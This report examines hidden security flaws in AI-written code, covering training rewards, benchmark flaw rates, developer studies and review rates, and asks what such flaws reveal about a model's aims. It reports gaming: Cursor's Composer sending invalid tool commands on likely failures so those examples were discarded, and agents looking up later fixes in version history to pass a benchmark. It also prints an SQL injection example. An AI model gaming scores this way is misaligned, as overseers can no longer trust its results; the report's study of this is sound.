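# Hidden security flaws in AI-written code as evidence of what language models aim at

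## What a hidden security flaw is and why it could reveal a model's aims

AI coding assistants are programs that write software from requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. The more capable assistants, called coding agents, also open files, run commands and test their own changes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work. The code often does what the developer asked but contains a security flaw, a weak point that lets an attacker misuse the program. The developer sees that the program works but usually does not notice the flaw.

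Hidden security flaws are a practical problem for anyone who ships software, and they also bear on the more theoretical question of what a language model's behaviour aims at. A company can say what it wants from a model, but training can only push the model towards what someone has managed to measure. If the measurement misses something the user cares about, the model's behaviour may satisfy the measurement but fail the user, and a hidden flaw is one way this could happen without anyone noticing.

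### How a coding assistant comes to be

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of existing text and code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering out files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines. None of the filters the paper lists concerns security. Training sets have since grown. Qwen (2026), the model team at Alibaba, used about 600 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of repository code for Qwen3-Coder-Next, in a mix that covers 370 programming languages.

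A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. During post-training, people, other models or automatic tests score what the model writes, and training shifts it towards whatever scored well. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, one program simulated a user and tried to run the proposed code, which filtered out answers that did not work. A judging model compared candidate answers in pairs for accuracy, usefulness and style. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or training reward, came largely from unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. Qwen's own models wrote many of these tests, and the team kept the ones on which independently written solutions agreed most. If most of the solutions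 shared a mistake, this selection could miss it.

Other companies train on different combinations of signals. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions paid workers who choose between answers, and says the intended result is an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reward depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also turns users' responses to the live model into reward and can release a retrained version every five hours.

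They report that the training pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never lower its score. Nobody had wanted this behaviour. It resulted from a gap in the scoring rule, which the team fixed by counting invalid commands as failures.

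Security can fall into the same kind of gap, because a unit test covers the inputs its author thought of and a customer notices whether the feature works. But some training does reward security. Qwen included tasks in which the model had to write secure code or repair vulnerable code, with checks on both function and security. How much of the training has such checks, and for which flaws, varies by model, and companies seldom publish it in detail.

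### One request, two programs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. Security specialists sort such flaws by type with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE hosts. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Each type, or CWE class, has a number. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a publicly known vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE identifier instead.

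CWE-89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database, and injection happens when text that a visitor typed ends up as part of the question. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a Python function that looks up a user by name. Here are two possible answers:

```python
# Joins strings
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
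    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Uses a parameter
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The joined version pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks and sends the whole string to the database. The parameterised version sends the query with a question mark as a placeholder and sends the name separately. Both versions would pass an ordinary test that adds a user called `alice`, calls the function and checks that her record comes back.

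Now let the visitor type `nobody' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after `nobody` closes the string early, and the joined query becomes:

```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = 'nobody' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the function returns every user's e-mail address. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes an attack of this form, and then a worse one on database servers that accept several statements at once, where the visitor can append a command that deletes the table's contents. The trick fails against the parameterised version because the database looks for a user whose name is literally that string and finds nobody, as explained in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit.

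| What the visitor types | Joined query returns | Parameterised query returns |
|---|---|---|
| `alice` | Alice's record | Alice's record |
| `nobody' OR 'a'='a` | every record | nothing |
| `O'Reilly` | a database error | O'Reilly's record |

In the last row, which adapts a case from MITRE's entry, an innocent surname with an apostrophe also breaks the joined query, so a tester who happened to include an O'Reilly would get an error and might find the flaw behind it. Whether a flaw is hidden therefore depends on who is looking, and a hidden flaw here is one that the requester would not notice by running the program or by reading it with ordinary care. A security engineer would spot this joined query at once. Other flaws are harder to see even for an expert, such as a missing check on whether the visitor may see a record, because no line of the code looks suspicious. Professionals do miss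 flaws. In a study of 44 developers, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure, although they knew that security would count.

The two versions of `find_user` differ in one of two properties that are easy to confuse. Functional correctness means that a program does what the requester asked on ordinary inputs, and researchers usually establish it by running tests. Security correctness means that the program also holds up against hostile inputs. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, write the combined requirement as a formula:

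$$y^{\text{sec}} = y^{\text{func}} \wedge \neg\, y^{\text{vuln}}$$

Here $y^{\text{func}}$ is 1 if the code passes all its functional tests, and $y^{\text{vuln}}$ is 1 if at least one prepared attack succeeds. Code counts as secure only if it works and every prepared attack fails. A successful attack proves that the code has a vulnerability, but code that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody tried, so Sun and colleagues treat such tests as an upper bound on security.

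The measured rate of insecure code also depends on which programs are counted. If 60 of 100 programs pass their functional tests and attacks succeed on 30 of those 60, then 30% of the batch is secure by the formula. But the 40 broken programs are little evidence about hidden flaws, because the requester would have noticed that they did not work. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) proposes counting insecure programs as a share of the working ones only, which gives 50% in this example and is a better measure of hidden flaws. Rates this high occur in practice. In BaxBench, a set of tasks in which models write the server side of web applications, attacks succeed on around half of the correct programs, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

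### Why a flaw could say something about aims

In this report, a model's *alignment target* means whatever its behaviour in fact aims at, such as the literal instruction, the user's interests or a judge's approval. When these require different behaviour, the target is the one the model's behaviour keeps following. A model can have an alignment target without having desires or a plan.

Most coding requests cannot reveal such a pattern. A program that crashes is bad for the user and looks bad to any judge, so a model that served the user and a model that served appearances would both avoid writing it. The two would behave differently only when the quality of the code differs from how good it looks, as with the joined query. The developer who asked for `find_user` does not want strangers to read the whole user table, so a model serving the developer's interests would write the parameterised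 version if it knew how. A model serving apparent success would have no reason to prefer that version, because both versions pass the same test and look equally finished.

These flaws are useful for studying a model's aims for two further reasons. First, the secure choice is often easy. OWASP calls parameterised queries simple to write, and Python's documentation tells programmers always to use placeholders, in a passage that *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial* (Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti, 2022) revised. Second, the outcome is definite, because an attack on a login page either works or fails. Effort is harder to judge in other kinds of work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual writing, but people can dispute whether an essay shows real effort.

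However, a model with no reason to avoid a flaw may also have no reason to write one. If a judge cannot tell the two versions of `find_user` apart, a model aiming at that judge's approval should be indifferent between them, and something else, most plausibly habit from pretraining, must determine which one it writes. The prediction is more definite when making code secure takes extra work that the judge sees and penalizes. Composer 2's reward, for example, includes a penalty that grows with the length of the model's work and the number of commands it runs. Under a rule like that, a model that stops to attack its own code incurs a larger penalty and gains nothing in return unless security is also part of the score.

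### Four explanations for the same flaw

There are four competing explanations for a hidden security flaw. The first is *approval-seeking*, in which the model aims at what a judge will rate as good, whether or not it is good, and so neglects whatever the judge cannot see. The second is *imitation*, in which the model reproduces patterns from its training data and the surrounding code, much of which is insecure. The third is *lack of ability*, in which the model does not know the safe form or cannot work out where this program needs it. The fourth is *security not requested*, in which the model does what the request says, and the request did not mention attackers. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, describes assistants in roughly these last terms, as tools that leave out security constraints unless someone explicitly directs otherwise.

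An older distinction, between misalignment and incompetence, divides these explanations unevenly. Chen and colleagues informally called a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what we want but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. (The quotation marks are theirs; they doubted that words like "intent" apply cleanly to such models.) Their more exact version gives sufficient conditions for misalignment: the model produces B where the user would prefer A, it can produce A, and it can tell when the user wants A from when the user wants B. For `find_user`, A is the parameterised query. If the model writes that query when someone adds a security reminder, a sentence asking for secure code, it was capable of A all along. It can presumably also tell an ordinary developer from a teacher who wants a vulnerable example for a class.

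Lack of ability cannot explain a flaw that meets these conditions, but approval-seeking, imitation and literal obedience still can, because each can lead a model that could have produced A to produce B. All three count as misalignment on this definition, with different alignment targets. Chen and colleagues had already considered more than one target. They thought Codex was best described as "trying" to continue its prompt, so that insecure code would lead to more insecure code. They also warned that a far more capable model trained on user approval might write code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful.

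Several of these explanations can apply to the same flaw. A model may have learned to build queries by joining strings from old code on GitHub. Post-training may not have corrected the habit because the code passed every test that covered it, and the developer may not have mentioned security. Each of these would then be part of the cause, and removing any one might have prevented the flaw. The mix of causes can also vary by CWE class. A model that reliably recognizes SQL injection may miss a subtle memory error in C.

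A raw flaw rate therefore cannot show which of the four explanations is right. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the first made it more likely, and all four lead us to expect plenty of flaws. If half of a model's working programs fall to attacks, that could be because no judge looked for the flaws, half of the comparable code on GitHub has them, the model gets the harder half wrong, or nobody asked for secure code. A change in the rate is more informative when only one circumstance has changed. Sun and colleagues gave coding agents identical tasks and altered only the security of other code in the repository. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when that other code was insecure, which imitation would predict but a fixed lack of ability would not.

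## How often assistants write vulnerable code

GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex models, in June 2021, and researchers had tested its code for flaws by August. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each chosen because completing it could introduce a particular type of flaw, and collected 1,689 completed programs. About 40% were vulnerable. Current assistants are far better programmers than that version of Copilot, so the figure is out of date, but many later tests use the same method.

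Most of the study used 54 scenarios in C and Python, three for each of 18 CWE classes from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Copilot offered up to 25 completions per scenario. The team dropped those that would not compile and checked the rest only for the flaw the scenario was about. The top-ranked suggestion, which a hurried developer would be most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

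Rates varied widely between scenarios. All 21 completions of a C program that lists a directory named by the user would let an attacker run other commands, while none of the 18 completions of a Python program that redirects certain web requests had the flaw. In the tests for SQL injection, 33 of 57 completions were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues counted cautiously, marking a program as safe if Copilot built a dangerous query but stopped before the line that would send it to the database. They did not test whether the programs worked, so the 40% they counted as vulnerable includes some broken ones.

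### Single functions

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, runs a test of this kind on new models every few months. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four CWE classes. Each task is a single function with a gap and a comment that describes the missing code. One task is nearly identical to the `find_user` example. The model can fill every gap safely or unsafely, and the instructions do not mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the completed code.

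Across more than 100 models, 45% of the completed tasks contained the flaw in 2025. The figure was 44% in July 2026, a pass rate of 56%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Veracode (2026) announced an average pass rate of 62% for the 18 models in the October 2026 round, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The averages combine two easy classes, SQL injection and weak cryptography (choosing an outdated algorithm), with two hard ones, cross-site scripting and log injection. Cross-site scripting happens when a web page includes a visitor's text without neutralising it, so that the text can carry a script into other people's browsers. Log injection happens when a program writes a visitor's text to its log file unfiltered, so that the text can forge entries there. The first column below comes from the *GenAI Code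 Security Report*. The other two come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's close reading of the October results.

| Share of tasks without the flaw | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 13% |

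A parameterised query is the right choice wherever its values come from. For the two hard classes, the right choice depends on whether a variable contains text from an untrusted source, and a single function often does not show this. Veracode acknowledges in the *GenAI Code Security Report* that the models "have no way of determining this information" from what they are given. A failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about a model's skill or its aims.

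The design also explains why so many scores are near 50%. A model that always wrote secure code in the easy classes and never in the hard ones would score exactly 50%. In Veracode's October 2025 update, 11 of the 20 models scored between 49% and 55%.

### Changes to whole repositories

Coding agents mostly change existing projects with many files, and tests of that work give worse results. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what you want and letting an agent write it with little supervision.) For each request, the human programmer who first added the feature had introduced a vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet, working through the agent program SWE-agent, produced a working solution for 57% of the requests, but one that was also secure for only 11.8%. Zhao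 and colleagues reported in a 2026 conference presentation that 79.3% of the solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure.

Ilya Kabanov, who publishes as The Weather Report, tested four newer models in July 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, another company that sells application security, paid for the study. Kabanov used 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but that 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and lacked the flaw the task was designed to expose.

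It is unclear whether the second range is a share of the working code, as Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page presents it, or of all answers, as Lagonsin words it. On either reading, more than half of the working programs had the flaw.

Kabanov also tried adding a general security reminder, which improved results on the repository tasks by 1 to 8 percentage points. Having the model first list who might attack the program and how (a threat model) raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model's planning notes included the right defence, but the code it then wrote was still vulnerable.

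In C and C++, a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to reconstruct the situations in which human programmers made such mistakes and put agents in the same position. Public vulnerability records usually show when a flaw was fixed but seldom when it was introduced, so the researchers traced each flaw back through the project's history. They then ran a proof-of-vulnerability program, which triggers the flaw, on the versions just before and after the suspected change to confirm that the flaw was absent before it and present after it. Only 254 of 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities survived these checks, and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects.

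The agent then received the old version of the project and a description of the change, with no mention of security. The projects average about 2,800 files. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried five agents and five models, and the best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. Not all the failures were hidden flaws, because an attempt also failed if it behaved differently from the human version on any of the project's own tests, which numbered 434 on average.

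### How researchers find the flaws

Pearce and colleagues and Veracode relied mainly on static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. A static scanner looks for known patterns, such as text from a web form reaching a database query. Scanning takes little effort and works on unfinished programs. But it finds only what somebody has written a rule for, and it raises false alarms when code is safe for a reason the rule doesn't cover. Veracode's scanner follows data from function to function but ignores the order of statements and which branch the program takes. The company chose its four CWE classes partly because the scanner is accurate on them, which makes the results more reliable but leaves out most kinds of flaw.

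A scan also passes empty functions. Code that is supposed to query a database, for example, can avoid SQL injection by never sending the query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that such code was extremely rare.

The alternative is to run the program and attack it. The attack has to be prepared beforehand and usually targets one flaw. If an agent avoids the human's original mistake but makes a new one, the attack fails and the code looks secure. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore also ran Semgrep, a static scanner, over each solution. Because Semgrep raises false alarms, they labelled code with new warnings "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable", but they still did not count it as secure. Some of the solutions they rejected may therefore have been secure.

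Some evaluations instead have a language model read the code and judge whether it is secure. A model judge can look for flaws that nobody has written a rule or an attack for, such as a missing permission check. However, it may have learned from much the same code as the model it judges and so miss the same flaws, and a confident comment in the code could sway it. How far its verdicts can be trusted depends on how accurately it judges code whose flaws experts or successful attacks have already confirmed.

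Errors of detection do more damage when flaws are rare. Let $p$ be the true share of vulnerable programs, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of safe programs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

A detector that catches 80% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag 38% of programs when 40% are vulnerable, because the two errors nearly cancel. If only 5% are vulnerable, it will flag 13.5%. A detector that estimates the rate well on a benchmark full of flaws could therefore badly overstate it in ordinary code.

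### Why the estimates differ so much

GPT-5.5 avoided the flaw in 68% of Veracode's tasks in July 2026. In the same month, it was one of the four models that scored between 24% and 36% in Kabanov's study. Both results can be right because the tests require different things.

| Measurement | What the model writes | Must it work? | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, Copilot | rest of a short program | no | about 60% |
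| Veracode, July 2026 average | part of one function | it must compile | 56% |
| Lagonsin on Kabanov, four models | snippets and repository changes | yes | 24–36% |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues, best agent | C/C++ repository changes | yes | 23.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | repository changes | yes | 11.8% |

In some rows, code passes only if it both works and is secure, so those scores would be lower even if the models were equally careful. The repository tasks also tend to involve flaws that depend on distant parts of a project, and each task is based on code where a human made a mistake. Half of Veracode's test, by contrast, covers two classes of flaw that models mostly avoid.

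The program around the model also matters. Veracode tests bare models, while an agent can read files and run tests. The security company Endor Labs keeps a public ranking of agents based on SusVibes. Early in 2026, its *Is AI coding safe?* reported security scores of 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent and 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor. Some agents had searched the project's version history, found the later repair and worked backwards from it. Endor Labs added a check for this. Without one, a ranking would overrate agents that look up the answer.

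Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 led Veracode's table in July 2026, but Secure Code Warrior, a company that trains developers in security, ranks it seventh of 16 in its *AI Trust Index*, behind the older GPT-5.1. The index scores each model by comparing its number of vulnerabilities with those of the other models, so a high score does not mean that the model's code is safe.

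A lead of one or two points on an 80-task test is not evidence that one model writes safer code than another. Each task is worth 1.25 points, and if we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Models tested on the same tasks are somewhat easier to compare than this margin suggests, but not enough to make such a small lead meaningful.

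### What the rates do not describe

These percentages apply to tasks where an insecure solution is easy to write, not to all AI-written code. Pearce and colleagues designed their scenarios so that a naive answer could contain the flaw, every gap in Veracode's tasks can be filled in an unsafe way, and the repository benchmarks start from known human failures. This is sensible for comparing models, because testing them on date formatting or button colours would reveal little about security.

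Veracode's 44% failure rate applies only to code that involves a choice of the kind Veracode tests. If one function in 20 involved such a choice, about 2% of all functions would have a flaw of this kind. Veracode's infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) notes that AI now writes about half of all committed code, then wrongly adds, "The same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase".

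However, an attacker needs only one flaw. An application with 200 such functions would contain ten of these choices, and if the failures were independent, the chance of at least one flaw would be $1 - 0.56^{10}$, or more than 99%. Most benchmarks also test for only the one flaw each task was designed to elicit, and Pearce and colleagues note that many of their generated files were vulnerable in more than one way. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) instead examined Copilot snippets that developers had kept in public projects and checked them for every CWE class its tools could detect, which comes closer to what developers encounter in practice.

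Several of the companies that publish these numbers profit from alarm about them. Veracode's July 2026 press release lists a Veracode product first among its recommendations. Vonk notes that the company's October post recommends using a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one. Checkmarx said that it neither designed Kabanov's tests nor influenced the conclusions. Commercial interest can't easily explain the high rates themselves, because Zhao and colleagues and Chen, Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, found results at least as bad. It is a better reason to distrust the headlines. In October 2026 Veracode called 73% a record that broke a "previous high of 68%", although its own July infographic lists the previous year's leader at 72%.

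### Function has improved faster than security

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that about half of the code in its tests compiled in 2023 and more than 95% did by early 2026, while the security pass rate stayed between 45% and 55% throughout. Kabanov's study shows the same pattern for code that works, which is a higher standard than compiling. The rate of correct solutions rose from 44–61% for an earlier generation of models to 83–95%, but security did not improve as much. In one of the two benchmarks, the model with the most correct solutions came last on security.

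The main exception before late 2026 was a group of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In October 2025 GPT-5 scored 70% on Veracode's tasks and GPT-5 Mini 72%, while the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason first scored 52%. Veracode suggested that the reasoning may act as an internal code review, or that OpenAI had trained these models on security. However, when Kabanov asked models to reason harder, their code was no more secure and the number of working solutions halved.

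The hard classes, cross-site scripting and log injection, account for half of the 80 tasks. To score 72%, GPT-5 Mini must have passed about 18 of these 40, even if it passed all the others. The functions seldom show where a text comes from, so it presumably passed by cleaning text as a precaution or by guessing the source from variable names.

Veracode first reported a meaningful gain in its October 2026 results. The average rose six points from July, but the July round had 11 models and the October round had 18, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models. The top score, 73%, is one point above GPT-5 Mini's score a year earlier.

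Anthropic's models show the clearest change. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025 and Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026. Opus 5.5 then scored 73%. OpenAI's leading scores over the same period were 72%, 68% and 73%. On this test, Anthropic's models have caught up with the level OpenAI's had reached a year earlier, and no developer's models have moved far beyond it.

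It is less clear which flaws the newest models have learned to avoid. Vonk noticed that the October figures for the four CWE classes average about 50%, below the 62% headline figure. Even if every model had a perfect record on the easy classes, SQL injection and cryptography, the average would be only 58% at the reported rates for the other two. Either the classes no longer have equal weight, or the breakdown includes older models that the headline figure leaves out. If it includes older models, the newest ones have improved on the hard classes by more than the three points the table shows for cross-site scripting, and Vonk's title is too pessimistic about them.

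The late-2026 models therefore narrow the gap between how often their code works and how often it is secure, but they don't close it. The two leaders still wrote the flaw in more than a quarter of tasks that involved filling in part of one function. Veracode's test doesn't measure whether they have also improved at changing whole repositories, where Kabanov found the widest gap only three months earlier.

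## Whether developers notice the flaws

Benchmarks score the code a model writes, but a developer can still reject or repair that code. Researchers have watched people program with and without an assistant to learn how many flaws get past the developer.

The best-known of these experiments is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023, first released in 2022). Of its 47 participants, 85% were students and the rest were professional programmers. The study randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant that ran on one of OpenAI's Codex models, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The instructions told participants that the problems were security-related.

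The researchers scored five tasks and dropped a sixth because its wording was too vague:

- **Encrypting and decrypting a text in Python.** Some assisted participants submitted substitution ciphers, which swap one letter for another and are trivial to break. Another received code with a sound modern cipher that failed to return the tag a recipient needs to detect tampering.
- **Signing a message in Python.** The assistant often chose a library whose own documentation warns that it is insecure. One participant added a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the flawed code.
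- **Opening a file only if it lies inside the directory `/safedir`.** The assistant's code typically checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check but leads outside, because `..` means the parent directory.
- **Adding a student to an SQL table in JavaScript.** The assistant often joined strings, as in the unsafe version of `find_user`.
- **Turning a whole number into text with commas, in C.** The assistant kept answering in other languages, and nobody copied its output directly.

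The table gives the share of participants in each group whose answer was secure, and then the share whose answer was both secure and correct. Some secure answers did not do what the task asked.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Secure and correct, with | Secure and correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Signing | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Directory | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
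| SQL | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. On the signing task, one of the 33 assisted participants gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 unassisted participants. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and allowed for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also gives two figures for the share of the unassisted group that wrote injectable SQL code, 7% in the text and 21% in the results table. The assisted group's 36% differs significantly from the first figure but not from the second.

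### Confidence and trust

After the tasks, participants rated how secure they thought their answers were. On every task, the assisted group's average rating was higher than the unassisted group's. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, average agreement that they had solved the task securely was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Within the assisted group, participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure code. Their average trust rating was 1.5 against 4.0 on the directory task, and 1.0 against 3.53 on the signing task. But the lower averages come from only four participants on the directory task and one on the signing task.

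The link between distrusting the assistant and writing safer code does not show that distrust made the code safer. Someone who knows why a path check is weak will distrust the assistant's version and also know how to fix it. Consistent with this, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's SQL answers into their own code, compared with 7% for participants with such experience.

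### A smaller effect in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little or no harm from an assistant. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half had an assistant, based on a less powerful Codex model, that offered completions as they typed. Three of the researchers then read every submission and counted its weaknesses, without knowing which group it came from.

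*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* summarises the result as an increase in critical bugs of at most 10%. Sandoval and colleagues measured no such increase. Per line of code, the assisted group had fewer severe weaknesses, by 22% in functions that passed their tests. The 10% is a tolerance that the researchers chose for a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine for checking that a treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse. If $\mu_1$ is the assisted group's true rate of severe weaknesses per line and $\mu_0$ the other group's, the test tries to rule out

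$$\mu_1 > 1.1\,\mu_0.$$

A rise of more than 10% is unlikely. The statistical test against a rise that large succeeded for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly failed for those that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). The data fit either a small rise or a fall, and the direction depends on the unit of comparison. The assisted group had 2.24 severe weaknesses per function that passed its tests, slightly more than the unassisted group's 2.14.

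Both groups left more than two severe weaknesses in the average function that appeared to work. The assisted group also accepted many flawed suggestions. In 24 of its submissions, the program stored a reference to an item's name where it needed a copy, which can leave it reading memory it has already released. In 17 of these, the mistake first appeared in a suggestion. Overall, people wrote 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the weaknesses, so they were about as error-prone as the model.

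The two experiments conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Perry and colleagues mostly set tasks that depend on choosing the right library or knowing a particular attack. On such tasks, a plausible suggestion can replace a search that would have turned up the safe method. Sandoval and colleagues tested careful handling of memory, which students get wrong with or without help. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task either. They also gave their participants two hours and graded whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues gave theirs two weeks and counted weaknesses per line. *Lost at C* did not measure how secure participants believed their code to be, so it is not evidence against the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found.

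### Professionals and newer assistants

Later studies have tested professionals with better models. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* reports on 44 freelance developers who each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the harder Gmail task, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. But none of the solutions the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the certificate it received belonged to the server it was contacting.

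The developers then said whether they agreed that they had solved each task securely. Over both tasks combined, 31 of 44 agreed when they had used Copilot, and the same number did when they had not. The professionals were badly overconfident, but Copilot did not make them more so. This is the best evidence against reading the confidence gap in Perry and colleagues' study as a general effect of AI assistance. Most of the overconfidence may simply come from seeing that the code runs.

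*From Preventive to Reactive* reports on 14 professional engineers who were observed working with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had just interviewed them about security, yet none mentioned security in their first request. Only two found a security problem that the task description had not pointed out. One saw that a profile page took the user's identity from the incoming request, so any user could edit anyone's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any concerns remained, and the answer included a risk the engineer had not thought of. The two came from different experience groups, and experience did not predict who would miss the flaws. One engineer was satisfied with the output but said he would not have been in his actual job, so the low stakes probably made people less careful.

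Some researchers plant the flaw themselves, which tests noticing more directly because they know it is there. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with formal security training, to write a comment database and an encryption program with ChatGPT. In one group, seven of eight participants submitted code with the planted flaw in both programs, and in the other, ten of 13 did. The smaller group is the better test of noticing because its members had the flawed code in front of them throughout. Programming expertise correlated only weakly with the number of flaws missed (−0.14, p = 0.53), but a study of 21 people in which most participants missed both flaws could hardly have detected a moderate benefit from expertise.

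Warnings help, but some developers still accept insecure code after receiving one. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelancers wrote code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested MD5, an outdated method that no longer protects passwords. Of the developers warned that the suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted weak code and believed it was secure.

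General scepticism doesn't reliably lead to checking either. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), students and freelancers voiced doubts about AI answers on security but still frequently copied the code. However, freelancers told both to use AI and to store passwords securely scored higher on security than participants who did not use AI. Even before AI assistants were common, in an earlier experiment on the same task, every student who received no security instruction stored the passwords as plain text.

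### How much agent-written code anyone reviews

All of these experiments tested the person who asked for the code. In an organised project, someone else may review the code before it is added to the project. On GitHub this usually happens through a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before someone merges it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and AI tools alone had reviewed most of the rest. By their counts, a human took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

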